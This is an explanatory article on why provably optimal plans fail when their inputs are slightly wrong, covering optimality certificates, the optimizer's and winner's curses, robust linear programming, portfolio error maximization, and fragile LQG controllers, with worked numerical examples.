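# Why optimized plans fail when their input assumptions are slightly wrong

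## What does a proof of optimality prove?

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to choose the best option from a permitted set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) dates its modern form to 1947, when George Dantzig developed the simplex algorithm for linear problems. Companies now use optimization software, called solvers, to route trucks, schedule staff and buy materials. For many problems, a solver can both find a plan and prove that no permitted plan scores better. But the proof takes the input numbers as given, and those numbers are usually estimates. So a provably optimal plan can still lose money or be impossible to carry out.

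An optimization problem has four parts. The decision is whatever the planner controls, such as how much to buy. The objective is the score to maximize or minimize, often profit or cost. The constraints are the limits a plan must respect. The inputs are the numbers, probability distributions or models the solver takes as given.

A small purchasing problem in the lecture notes of Delage (2024), *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, has all four. A company makes two drugs from an active agent, which it extracts from either of two raw materials. It must decide how much of each material to buy and how much of each drug to make, and it wants the highest profit. It can spend at most $100,000, it needs enough active agent for the drugs it makes, and it has limited storage, labour and equipment. Raw material 1 costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent per kilogram.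 Raw material 2 costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. The main inputs for the drugs are these:

| Per 1,000 packs | Drug I | Drug II |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | $6,200 | $6,900 |
| Active agent needed | 0.5 g | 0.6 g |
| Operating cost | $700 | $800 |

The best plan under these inputs is to buy about 439 kg of raw material 2 and none of raw material 1, and to make 17,552 packs of Drug I, for a profit of $8,820. A plan that is optimal if every input is exactly right is called a nominal plan.

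The proof limits how much profit each dollar can earn. The agent costs $10,000 per gram from raw material 1 and 199.90 / 0.02 = $9,995 per gram from raw material 2. So 1,000 packs of Drug I cost at least 0.5 × 9,995 + 700 = $5,697.50 to make. They sell for $6,200, so the profit is at most 8.82 cents per dollar spent. The same calculation for Drug II gives about 1.5 cents. With $100,000 to spend, no permitted plan can therefore earn more than about $8,820, which is what the nominal plan earns.

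### What the certificate covers

This argument is a certificate of optimality, which is a checkable proof that no permitted plan scores better under the stated inputs. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduces a file format for such proofs. For a linear problem, the proof multiplies the constraints by suitable numbers and adds them to get a limit on the objective. One example in the paper minimizes 2x + y, subject to 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1, so no permitted solution can score below 1. For the drug company, the multipliers are about 0.0882 on the budget and 10,877 on the active agent. Anyone who has them can check the result with a pocket calculator, without trusting the solver or rerunning it.

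Whole numbers make this harder. If the company had to buy its material in 100 kg drums, a solver would typically split the problem into cases (at most four drums, or at least five), find a limit for each, and split again where the limit was too weak. The certificate then has to cover every case. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) points out that checking that a plan is permitted stays easy, but checking that it is the best one can mean going through a very large number of cases. To settle one case of a mathematical conjecture, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) produced certificates for 38 subproblems, 14 gigabytes in all, which a separate program checked in about 33 minutes of computing time. These certificates cover only the solver's reasoning inside each subproblem.

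Nearly all solvers round their arithmetic and accept small errors, so they cannot produce a certificate that an outsider could check, according to Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. Their own open-source solver, SCIP, now has an exact mode that can produce one, but it is slow. Of 350 benchmark runs that at least one version of SCIP finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and the ordinary mode 342. The certificate format also cannot yet cover the step in which SCIP simplifies a problem before solving it.

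Suppose, though, that the certificate is complete and a checker has accepted it. According to Hojny and colleagues, such a file contains the problem in exact arithmetic, the optimal solution with its claimed bounds, and the chain of reasoning that connects them. For the drug company, the problem would include the figure of exactly 1/50 of a gram of active agent per kilogram of raw material 2. The checker confirms that everything afterwards follows from that figure, but this doesn't involve testing the raw material.

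If the true content is 0.0196 grams, 2% lower, then raw material 2 costs about $10,199 per gram of agent and raw material 1 is the cheaper source. The same argument then proves that the optimal plan is instead to buy 877 kg of raw material 1, which earns $8,772. Under the original inputs, this plan earned only $48 less than the optimal one. Both proofs are correct, but each proves only that its plan is optimal if its inputs are right. Which proof is useful to the company depends on how much agent raw material 2 actually contains.

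### Two ways to fail

A company that followed the first proof now owns 439 kg of the weaker material, which contains too little active agent to make the planned 17,552 packs. The plan therefore violates a constraint. The obvious repair is to make fewer packs. Delage calculates that output then falls to 17,201 packs and profit falls by 22%, to $6,889, because of a 2% error in an input.

These two failures can occur separately. An error in the selling price of Drug I affects only the objective. If the assumed price were 2% too high, the company would earn about $2,180 less than predicted. This is a larger loss than the weak raw material causes, but the company would still make every pack it had planned. Only errors in the constraints can make a plan impossible to carry out. Delage imagines that the company had promised to deliver exactly 17,552 packs, so that a shortfall might force some patients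 to break off their treatment. Repairing a plan is not always as simple as in this drug example, which also appears in *Robust Linear Optimization*. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn there that some plans must be completely reshaped before they become feasible again.

The estimated value of a plan is its worth according to the analysis, here $8,820. Its true value is its expected worth in the real world. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the true value as the answer an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. It compares a $50,000 consulting study, which yields an estimate, with the millions of dollars that it might cost to calculate the true value (passage reprinted in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). Usually nobody learns the true value, because the company sees only one outcome, a single draw from a distribution whose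 average is the true value.

Postdecision disappointment is the amount by which a chosen plan's estimated value exceeds the value it delivers. With the weak raw material, it is $8,820 − $6,889 = $1,931. A single disappointment may be bad luck, but Smith and Winkler show that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They call this effect the optimizer's curse.

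### How inputs go wrong

The 2% error above is noise in the measurement of the active agent. Better instruments or more samples would shrink it.

Other inputs, such as next month's demand, become known only after the company has to decide. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish these from inputs that suffer from measurement error. The natural input for them is a probability distribution, which can also be wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treat the content of raw material 2 as equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below 0.02 grams. The average is then exactly right, but the predicted profit is still too high. A rich delivery only leaves some agent unused, so profit stays at $8,820, while a poor one cuts it to $6,889. The plan therefore earns about $7,854 on average, about $965 less than predicted. The mistake of replacing an uncertain quantity with its average is known as the flaw of averages.

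A planner who uses the whole distribution avoids that mistake but depends on having the right probabilities. If four deliveries in five are poor, the plan's true value drops to about $7,275. Kuhn and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many practical settings to assume the distribution is known precisely, and note that optimized plans can be sensitive to errors in it.

Misspecification is an error in the form of the model. The drug model assumes that the extracted agent is proportional to the material bought. If extraction works less well in large batches, no single figure for the content is correct, and a thousand further tests on small samples would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) makes the corresponding distinction for models learned from data. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample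 and shrinks as the sample grows, while approximation error comes from restricting the search to one class of models and does not depend on sample size.

In practice the categories overlap. A distribution may be wrong because there was too little data, an error close to noise, or because of an assumption such as independence between suppliers, which is misspecification. A planner mainly needs to know whether more data of the same kind would help.

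### How much can the chosen plan lose?

An elementary bound connects errors in the inputs to the quality of the decision. van de Poll (2026), in *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity*, uses it to study how organizations choose among possible reforms. Suppose that the estimated value of every permitted plan lies within ε of its true value. Suppose also that the chosen plan's estimate lies within δ of the highest estimate. Let b be the plan that is truly best and c the plan that the company chooses. Then:

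- true(b) ≤ est(b) + ε, because the estimate for b is off by at most ε;
- est(b) ≤ est(c) + δ, because no estimate beats that of c by more than δ;
- est(c) ≤ true(c) + ε, because the estimate for c is also off by at most ε.

Putting the three lines together gives

true(b) − true(c) ≤ 2ε + δ.

The valuation error ε counts twice because the analysis may both underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. A certificate of optimality makes δ zero but doesn't reduce ε.

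Suppose ε = $500 and δ = $200. The best plan is worth $9,000 but is estimated at $8,500, and another plan is worth $7,800 but is estimated at $8,300. A search that stops within $200 of the highest estimate may return the second plan, and the company then loses $1,200, the most the bound allows. Requiring a proof of optimality would lower the worst-case loss to $1,000, while keeping the same search and halving the valuation error would lower it to $700. Once a search is reasonably good, more accurate inputs can easily be worth more than a proof.

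One advantage of the certificate is that it makes δ known. A search method without a guarantee may well have found the best plan, but van de Poll notes that its stopping gives no valid figure for δ.

For the drug company, a 2% shortfall in raw material 2 puts the estimate for any permitted plan off by less than $2,000, if the company always makes fewer packs when the agent runs short. With a certificate, the bound on the loss is therefore $4,000. The actual loss against the best plan is 8,772 − 6,889 = $1,883, well below the bound, as is often the case with worst-case bounds. This loss differs from the disappointment of $1,931, which compares the chosen plan with its own estimate.

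That calculation required knowing the size and source of the error, which are normally unknown. The bound is hard to apply because ε must hold for every permitted plan, including those nobody has tried. A low average error is not enough, because a model can be accurate for nearly all plans but far too optimistic about one, and a solver that maximizes the estimate may well return that one.

Data can sometimes supply a uniform ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a result that carries over directly to plans. If outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and there are N plans, then a sample of

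n ≥ ln(2N/α) / (2ε²)

independent observations is enough for every plan's average score in the sample to lie within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − α. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, one plan needs 738 observations and a million plans need 3,501. So the number of plans costs surprisingly little, although halving ε quadruples the data.

The conditions are hard to meet. The observations must come from the same distribution that the plan will face, and each one must reveal how every plan would have done. Sales records can come close, since a planner who knows a day's demand can work out what any order would have earned. But most records of past decisions show only what happened under the plan that was used. van de Poll describes a college with 36 working practices that could each take one of three forms, giving about 150 million billion combinations. The data came from 13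 teams, and the best available model of teacher absence had an R² of 0.014, hardly better than predicting the same average for every team. A solver might well find the combination that scores highest under such a model and certify it as optimal, but the college would still have no figure for ε.

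## Why does the best-looking option disappoint?

Even without a figure for ε, a planner can predict that the estimate for a chosen plan will tend to be too high. Suppose a company compares three equally good projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. A project is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. This bias is called the optimizer's curse, and Smith and Winkler suggest that it may be one reason executives distrust the analyses they receive.

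### The proof

As before, b is the option that is truly best and c is the one the company chooses, here the one with the highest estimate. Hold the true values fixed and write E for the average over all the errors that the analysis might have made. An estimate is unbiased if E[est(i)] = true(i). The proof in Ben-Haim then comes down to three steps:

- E[est(c)] ≥ E[est(b)], because no estimate beats that of c;
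- E[est(b)] = true(b), because the estimates are unbiased;
- true(b) ≥ E[true(c)], because no option is worth more than b.

Together they give

E[est(c)] ≥ true(b) ≥ E[true(c)].

The second step works for b because the errors don't affect which option is truly best. It would fail for c because the errors do affect which option c is. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve. Expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate. If the company is minimizing cost, the signs flip and the lowest estimate is too low.

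The middle term, true(b), splits the disappointment into two parts. The gap between E[est(c)] and true(b) is estimated value that no option could have delivered, and the gap between true(b) and E[true(c)] is value the company loses by choosing a worse option.

### How large is it?

If all the options are equally good, no choice can be wrong, so only the first gap remains. Smith and Winkler calculated its size for independent, normally distributed errors. The figure for 30 options comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

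| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $100,000, the best-looking of ten equally valuable projects falls short of its estimate by about $154,000 on average.

Expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, it is at most σ√(2 ln n) with n options, whatever the true values and however the errors are correlated. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error, and each of those exponentials averages exp(t²σ²/2). So the largest error averages at most (ln n)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this gives the bound. For a million options the bound is about 5.3 standard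 deviations, while the actual figure is about 4.9 if the options are equally good and their errors are independent.

A plan with many small choices can disappoint more. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a version that the statistician Andrew Gelman worked out with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler. A planner faces many separate situations, picks the better-looking of two options in each, and uses the winning estimates to value the whole plan. Suppose the two options are always equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $1,000. Each choice adds about $564 to the forecast on average. Over 1,000 choices, ordinary errors would mostly cancel, but these add up to about $564,000, give or take $26,000.

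### Options that really differ

Smith and Winkler call equal options the worst case, in a sense. If one option is far better than the rest, it nearly always wins, and its own estimate is unbiased. They simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures they printed were too low, as a consultant named Tim Nieman noticed. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give the figures in the last two columns here:

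| Separation Δ | Winning estimate above best true value | Value lost through wrong choices | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 92% |

The 2006 paper reported the numbers in the second column as the total disappointment. The correction attributes this to an error in the simulation model, which apparently left out the value lost through wrong choices. That loss is largest when the options are moderately far apart, because a wrong choice loses little value when they are nearly equal and rarely happens when they are far apart.

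Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that options rarely have equal true values, and that the curse matters less the more those values vary. They are right when the list of options is short, but much of the problem returns when it is long. Suppose true values follow a bell curve three times as wide as that of the errors. Errors then account for a tenth of the variance in the estimates and, on average, a tenth of the winner's lead over the average option. Among a million options, the winning estimate is about 15.4 standard deviations of the error above the average option, and about 1.5 of that is error. The other 13.8 is real, so the wide search was still well worth making.

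### When the wrong option wins

Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. This holds if all the estimates are equally noisy and the company has no other reason to prefer one option. The option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet, and a company that knows about the curse should budget for less than the estimate.

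When some estimates are noisier than others, the noise can change which option looks best. Suppose one option is worth 50 and the company knows this exactly. Nine others are worth 45 each, but their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 8. Each noisy estimate has a 0.734 probability of staying below 50, so the probability that all nine do is 0.734⁹, or about 6%. A worse option therefore looks best about 94% of the time.

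The highest estimate averages about 57, but the option chosen on that basis is worth only about 45.3 on average. About 4.7 of this 11.7 shortfall is a real loss compared with taking the sure option. Choosing at random would do slightly better, averaging 45.5, because it would pick the sure option 10% of the time.

The example is adapted from a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which describes nine boxes of gold coins with noisy labels. The labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but every box held 45 coins. A company can avoid the mistake by discounting noisier estimates more heavily, as Bayes' rule does.

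The more options a planner compares, the more estimation errors affect which one looks best. Suppose one group of options is worth 50 each, with errors of standard deviation 4, and another is worth 45 each, with errors of standard deviation 8. With two options in each group, the better group has the higher top estimate on average. With six in each, the average top estimates are about equal, and with 30, the worse group's is higher by about 3. According to *A normative theory of luck* (2023), the organization theorist James March described the limiting case in 1991, in which so many firms compete that the top performer is probably the one whose results vary most, whatever its average.

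### Extreme estimates as a warning

In the example with the sure option, an estimate of 60 is a worse sign than an estimate of 50, because only the noisy options can reach 60 and they are all worth 45.

Denrell and Liu studied the same effect in people and firms in a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. One of their models adds noise to skill, and in the other, early success makes later success more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that very skilled people are rare and moderately skilled people are common, so when luck is strong enough, lucky people of moderate skill can outnumber very skilled people at the top. The highest performers are then less skilled on average than those just below them.

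Much depends on how often extreme errors occur. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, use a model in which half of all firms have skill 1 and half have skill 0, and performance is skill plus noise. With normal noise, a better performance is always better evidence. A firm that scores 2 has an 82% chance of being skilled, and one that scores 5 has a 99% chance. They compare this with a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. For a score p, the odds that the firm is skilled are then

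(1 + p²) / (1 + (p − 1)²).

The probability peaks at 72% when the score is about 1.6. It falls to 60% at a score of 5 and 55% at 10, which is only slightly better than chance.

Denrell and colleagues also simulated repeated selection among 50 firms, replacing the worst 10% each period. When each firm kept the same long-tailed noise throughout, the share of skilled firms first rose and then fell back towards one half. When the noise was redrawn each period, the share kept rising. A planner therefore gains nothing by ranking options again on the same estimates, but does gain from a new evaluation whose errors are independent of the earlier ones.

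Data on careers fit the pattern, though less cleanly. *A normative theory of luck* reports an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40 to 45, and acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single. In a 2023 study of 59,000 Swedish men by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, which Oikofuge summarizes, scores on a cognitive test stopped rising with earnings above about 600,000 kronor a year and dipped slightly among the highest earners. These studies can't show that noise alone causes the pattern, because fame and family background also affect success, and a cognitive test measures only part of what makes someone good at a job.

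Extreme results deserve even more suspicion if the people being evaluated can influence the noise. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) analyses an agent who wants to keep a position and can make the signal of their quality more or less noisy. In equilibrium, the evaluator keeps the agent only if the signal falls in a middle range, and rejects very good signals as well as very bad ones.

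### Errors that options share

Estimates for rival plans often depend on the same inputs. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil field, where every development plan may rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If an error in that figure adds $5 million to every plan's estimated value, the forecasts are less certain, but the error doesn't add to the optimizer's curse because the plans' ranking stays the same.

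How much the best-looking option disappoints depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated. For example, an analysis might be equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two equally good options by $1 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winning estimate is $500,000 too high on average. If both errors always go in the same direction, the average excess is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, the winning estimate is always $1 million too high. For equally good options with normal errors, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies the average disappointment by √(1 − ρ) compared with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

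An error shared by several options may not change their ranking, but it can distort how they compare with an option that doesn't share it. For example, overestimating the oil in a field may leave the ranking of the development plans intact but lead the company to develop a field it should have left alone, because the value of leaving the oil in the ground doesn't depend on how much there is.

Analysts can also lose the protection by estimating a shared factor more than once. In *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Alice and Bob each assess one way to reduce carbon emissions. Each multiplies an estimate of the reduction by their own estimate of how valuable such reductions are. Suppose they know that Alice's option saves 11 tonnes and Bob's saves 10, but their figures for the value of a tonne have independent errors of 30%. Alice's better option then comes out ahead only about 59% of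 the time. If they both used the same figure, it would always come out ahead.

Shared inputs also explain why the drug company doesn't face infinite disappointment, even though it has infinitely many permitted plans. The plans all depend on the same few numbers, and the main choice is between two raw materials that cost almost the same per gram of active agent. If the estimate of each material's active-agent content has an independent error of 2%, each cost per gram is off by about $200. On average, the material that looks cheaper will then cost about 0.56 × $200, or $113, more per gram than it seems to.

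### From oil auctions to the optimizer's curse

Three engineers at the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described a closely related problem in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had to prevent a repeat. They pointed out that since 1950, oil companies had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than a local credit union would have paid. They explained that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued. So even if its estimates are right on average for all the tracts it bids on, they will tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. A model in Oren and Williams's *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supports this claim and extends it to more general conditions.

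Research on corporate investment reached a similar result without any auction. Rasmusen (1992) traces it to Brown (1974) and Smidt (1979), who noted that a firm's estimates for the projects it adopts will look over-optimistic because it rejects projects with low estimates. This happens even if the firm never compares projects with each other. Suppose every project would exactly break even, and the firm adopts each one whose estimated profit is positive. If the estimation errors are normally distributed, the adopted projects' estimated profits will average 0.8 standard deviations of the error. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between a decision's actual and estimated results "postdecision surprise," a term Smith and Winkler adopted.

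Capen and his colleagues called their effect the winner's curse. It arises when many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas the optimizer's curse arises when one planner estimates the values of many. Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the coins' value, and the winning bid above it. If ten bidders make independent, unbiased estimates of one object, the highest is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, the same as for ten equally good options.

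The winner of an auction pays a price based on an inflated estimate, and so may lose money on an object that was worth buying at a lower price. A bidder can guard against this by bidding less. By contrast, a planner who subtracts the same amount from every estimate gets a more accurate forecast but still chooses the same plan.

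## Why can a tiny input error wreck a plan?

Optimization often produces plans in which a small input error has a large effect, either because the plan sits exactly on its limits or because it depends on tiny differences between similar options. The optimizer's curse can't do much harm if every plan's estimated value is within 0.1% of its true value, but inputs accurate to 0.1% don't guarantee that.

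### Plans with no slack

A linear problem usually has an optimal plan at a corner of the permitted set, where at least as many constraints hold exactly as there are decisions. The drug company makes four decisions, and its nominal plan meets four constraints exactly. The plan spends the whole budget, uses all the active agent, buys no raw material 1 and makes no Drug II. Keeping some money or agent in reserve would lower the predicted profit, and the objective includes no reward for safety.

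If the error in a constraint is equally likely to go either way, a plan with no slack violates that constraint half the time. With ten such constraints and independent errors, all ten hold only 1 time in 1,024. The odds are even worse because the company is more likely to choose a material whose content it has overestimated.

### A small difference between large numbers

How badly a constraint fails depends on the size of the quantities in it. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives an example from PILOT4, a linear problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints in the well-known NETLIB library of test problems. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. In the optimal plan found by the solver CPLEX, eight of those variables are nonzero. One has a coefficient of exactly 1 and contributes about 104,958. The other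 seven have coefficients such as −8.598819 and together subtract about 104,935. The resulting sum, about 23.4, is exactly the minimum required.

The coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem. Coefficients like −8.598819 usually describe a technology or a forecast, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that anyone knows them to more than three or four digits. If all seven of these coefficients are off by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by about 105, from 23.4 to about −82, a shortfall of some 450% of the requirement. An error of 0.022% would be enough to reduce the sum to zero.

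Errors rarely all go in the worst direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors, with each coefficient independently off by up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the draws, and in 18% of them the shortfall exceeded 150% of the requirement. The average violation they report, 125%, is arithmetically possible only if it covers just the draws that failed. Independent errors don't cancel much here because a single term makes up half of the amount subtracted.

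These percentages are high partly because the requirement is small. The shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of each quantity in the subtraction. If the operator could buy 105 units elsewhere at a normal price, the error would hardly matter, but if the constraint is a physical limit, the plan is impossible. The drug company has a milder version of the same problem. Its $8,820 profit is the difference between about $108,820 in revenue and $100,000 in spending, so a 2% loss of output reduced its profit by 22%.

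*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems to find out how common such failures are. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which numbers were uncertain. According to their later survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), they treated simple fractions and coefficients in equality constraints as exact, and everything else as uncertain. Random errors of 0.01% made the nominal plan violate some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. That figure must come from a different constraint, since errors of 0.01% can make constraint 372 fall short by at most 45%.

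About one problem in seven failed on this scale, leaving 77 that did not. The failures could be prevented with little loss, since protecting the plans against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

Carrying out a plan imprecisely can do the same damage as imprecise data, because using 0.1% too much of something has the same effect as a 0.1% error in its coefficients. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show this for an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer weights each ring's signal to aim for a response between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible elsewhere. The optimal design limits the unwanted response to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the unwanted response in 100 simulated antennas ranged from 97 to 536. For such small errors to have this effect, the weights' absolute values must add up to more than 170,000,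 with positive and negative weights nearly canceling to produce a signal of about 1.

### Near-duplicate options

Large weights that nearly cancel are typical when some options are almost identical. The best-known case is mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It sets how much to invest in each asset by trading off expected return against variance. Weights can be negative if the investor can sell short, which means borrowing an asset and selling it.

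Suppose two assets are equally risky, their returns have a correlation of 0.95, and each is expected to earn 5% more than a risk-free investment. The optimal split is 50/50. If the estimate for the first asset rises to 6%, the optimal weights become 227% and −127%. In general, for two equally risky assets with expected returns r₁ and r₂ above the risk-free rate and correlation ρ, let

k = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂) and A = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

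The optimal weight on the first asset is then ½ + Ak/2. Here k is 1/11 and A is 39. If the true returns are equal, the lopsided portfolio has the same expected return as an even split, but its variance is (1 + Ak²) times as large. The table shows the result when the investor expects 6% and 5% but both assets really earn 5%.

| Correlation | A | Weights chosen | Extra volatility compared with 50/50 |
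|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55% / 45% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 64% / 36% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 136% / −36% | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 227% / −127% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 955% / −855% | 63% |

Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the major problem with mean-variance optimization is its tendency to maximize the effects of input errors. The resulting portfolio, he warned, could be worse than one that weights all assets equally. This problem became known as error maximization. Michaud still thought optimization was better than many ad hoc methods at using information and respecting a client's constraints.

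In a 2006 article, Mark Kritzman dismissed the charge of hypersensitivity to input errors as hype, according to Michaud's 2019 *Comment on* that article. *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, by Kritzman, William Kinlaw and David Turkington, also lists this hypersensitivity as a fallacy in its chapter *Error Maximization*. Another chapter, *Estimation Error*, explains that errors can greatly shift the weights of close substitutes, but that this matters little because the substitutes behave so similarly.

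The table partly supports this reply. At a correlation of 0.95, the weights move by 177 percentage points while volatility rises by only 15%. An investor who can't sell short could go no further than a 100/0 split, which raises volatility by 1.3%. The reply is convincing for a few broad asset classes without short selling. It is much weaker for portfolios of nearly identical assets with no limit on short selling, where the same error raises volatility by 63% at a correlation of 0.99.

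### Equal weights against optimized portfolios

In *1/N* (2006), published in 2009 as *Optimal versus naive diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested how much these errors matter with real returns. They compared 14 portfolio models, many of them designed to cope with estimation error, with a rule that puts an equal share of wealth into each of N assets. For each of seven datasets, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, held the resulting portfolio for one month, then moved the window forward a month. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

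None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights. On a dataset of US stock sectors, plain mean-variance optimization had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when it could use the whole dataset in advance. With only past data, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. On a set of international stock indexes, the optimized weight on the US index ranged from −105,096% to 32,176%. These extremes arise partly because the study scales the weights to add up to 100%, which magnifies them when their original sum is close to zero.

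DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimization needs. Suppose the investor knows all the variances and correlations and has to estimate only the N expected returns, using M months of data. The expected cost of the errors is proportional to N/M. The potential gain is proportional to S² − s², where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and s is that of equal weights. On average, then, optimizing wins only if

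M > N / (S² − s²).

With 25 assets and values based on the US stock market (S = 0.15 and s = 0.12), this comes to about 3,100 months, or more than 250 years. With 50 assets, it is twice as long. If S is 0.40 and s is 0.20, about 17 years are enough for 25 assets. Optimization does best with few assets, a long record and a large potential advantage.

Kritzman objects that the studies favouring equal weights used naive forecasts extrapolated from five years of past returns, and reports that optimization did better with simple, sensible expectations. The main results of DeMiguel and colleagues use ten years, but they too rely on past averages. Poor return forecasts don't fully explain the results, however, because some of the 14 models ignore expected returns and minimize variance alone, and these didn't consistently beat equal weights either.

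Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy significantly beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, although more strategies did so on some datasets than in the original study. After trading costs, plain mean-variance optimization had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one set of 24 portfolios, against 0.19 for equal weights. On a set of industry portfolios, its ratio was only 0.06, against 0.22 for equal weights. These results show that optimizing with poorly estimated returns is unreliable, not that optimization is useless.

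### Controllers on the edge of instability

In the portfolio example, the damage grows steadily with the error. In other systems, a plan works well until the error passes some threshold, then fails completely. Control engineers guard against this by measuring a controller's stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes deviations grow instead of shrink.

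Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard design method, assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise and minimizes a quadratic penalty on deviations from the target and on control effort. The controller can't observe the system's full state, so it estimates the state from noisy measurements. When a controller does observe the full state, the optimal continuous-time design is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the system responds only half as strongly as the model assumes. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors in the model.

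The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Suppose the real system responds m times as strongly to the controller as the model assumes, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Stability then requires both

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The designer sets q, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of random disturbances relative to measurement noise. If both are 60, then d and f are 10, and m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. A system that responds just over 1% too strongly therefore becomes unstable under its optimal controller. If both are 996,000, an excess of one part in a million is enough.

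Not every LQG controller is fragile, but Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each one. The issue still comes up at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory with more than 300 controllers in each detector. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, report that the optimal solutions there tend to be barely stable, so small changes in the instrument or in the numerical calculation can make them unstable. They add a robustness requirement to the optimization, which yields controllers that have acceptable margins and resemble the ones engineers design by hand.

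### When a small error hardly matters

Many optimized plans lose little from a small input error, because the best choice lies in the interior of the permitted set, at the top of a smooth curve. Suppose a shop that charges p dollars sells 1,000 − 10p units, so its revenue is p(1,000 − 10p). The best price is $50, which brings in $25,000. If the shop overestimates the 1,000 as 1,020, it charges $51 and earns $24,990. The 2% input error costs it $10, or 0.04% of its revenue. A 10% error would cost it 1%, and a 20% error 4%.

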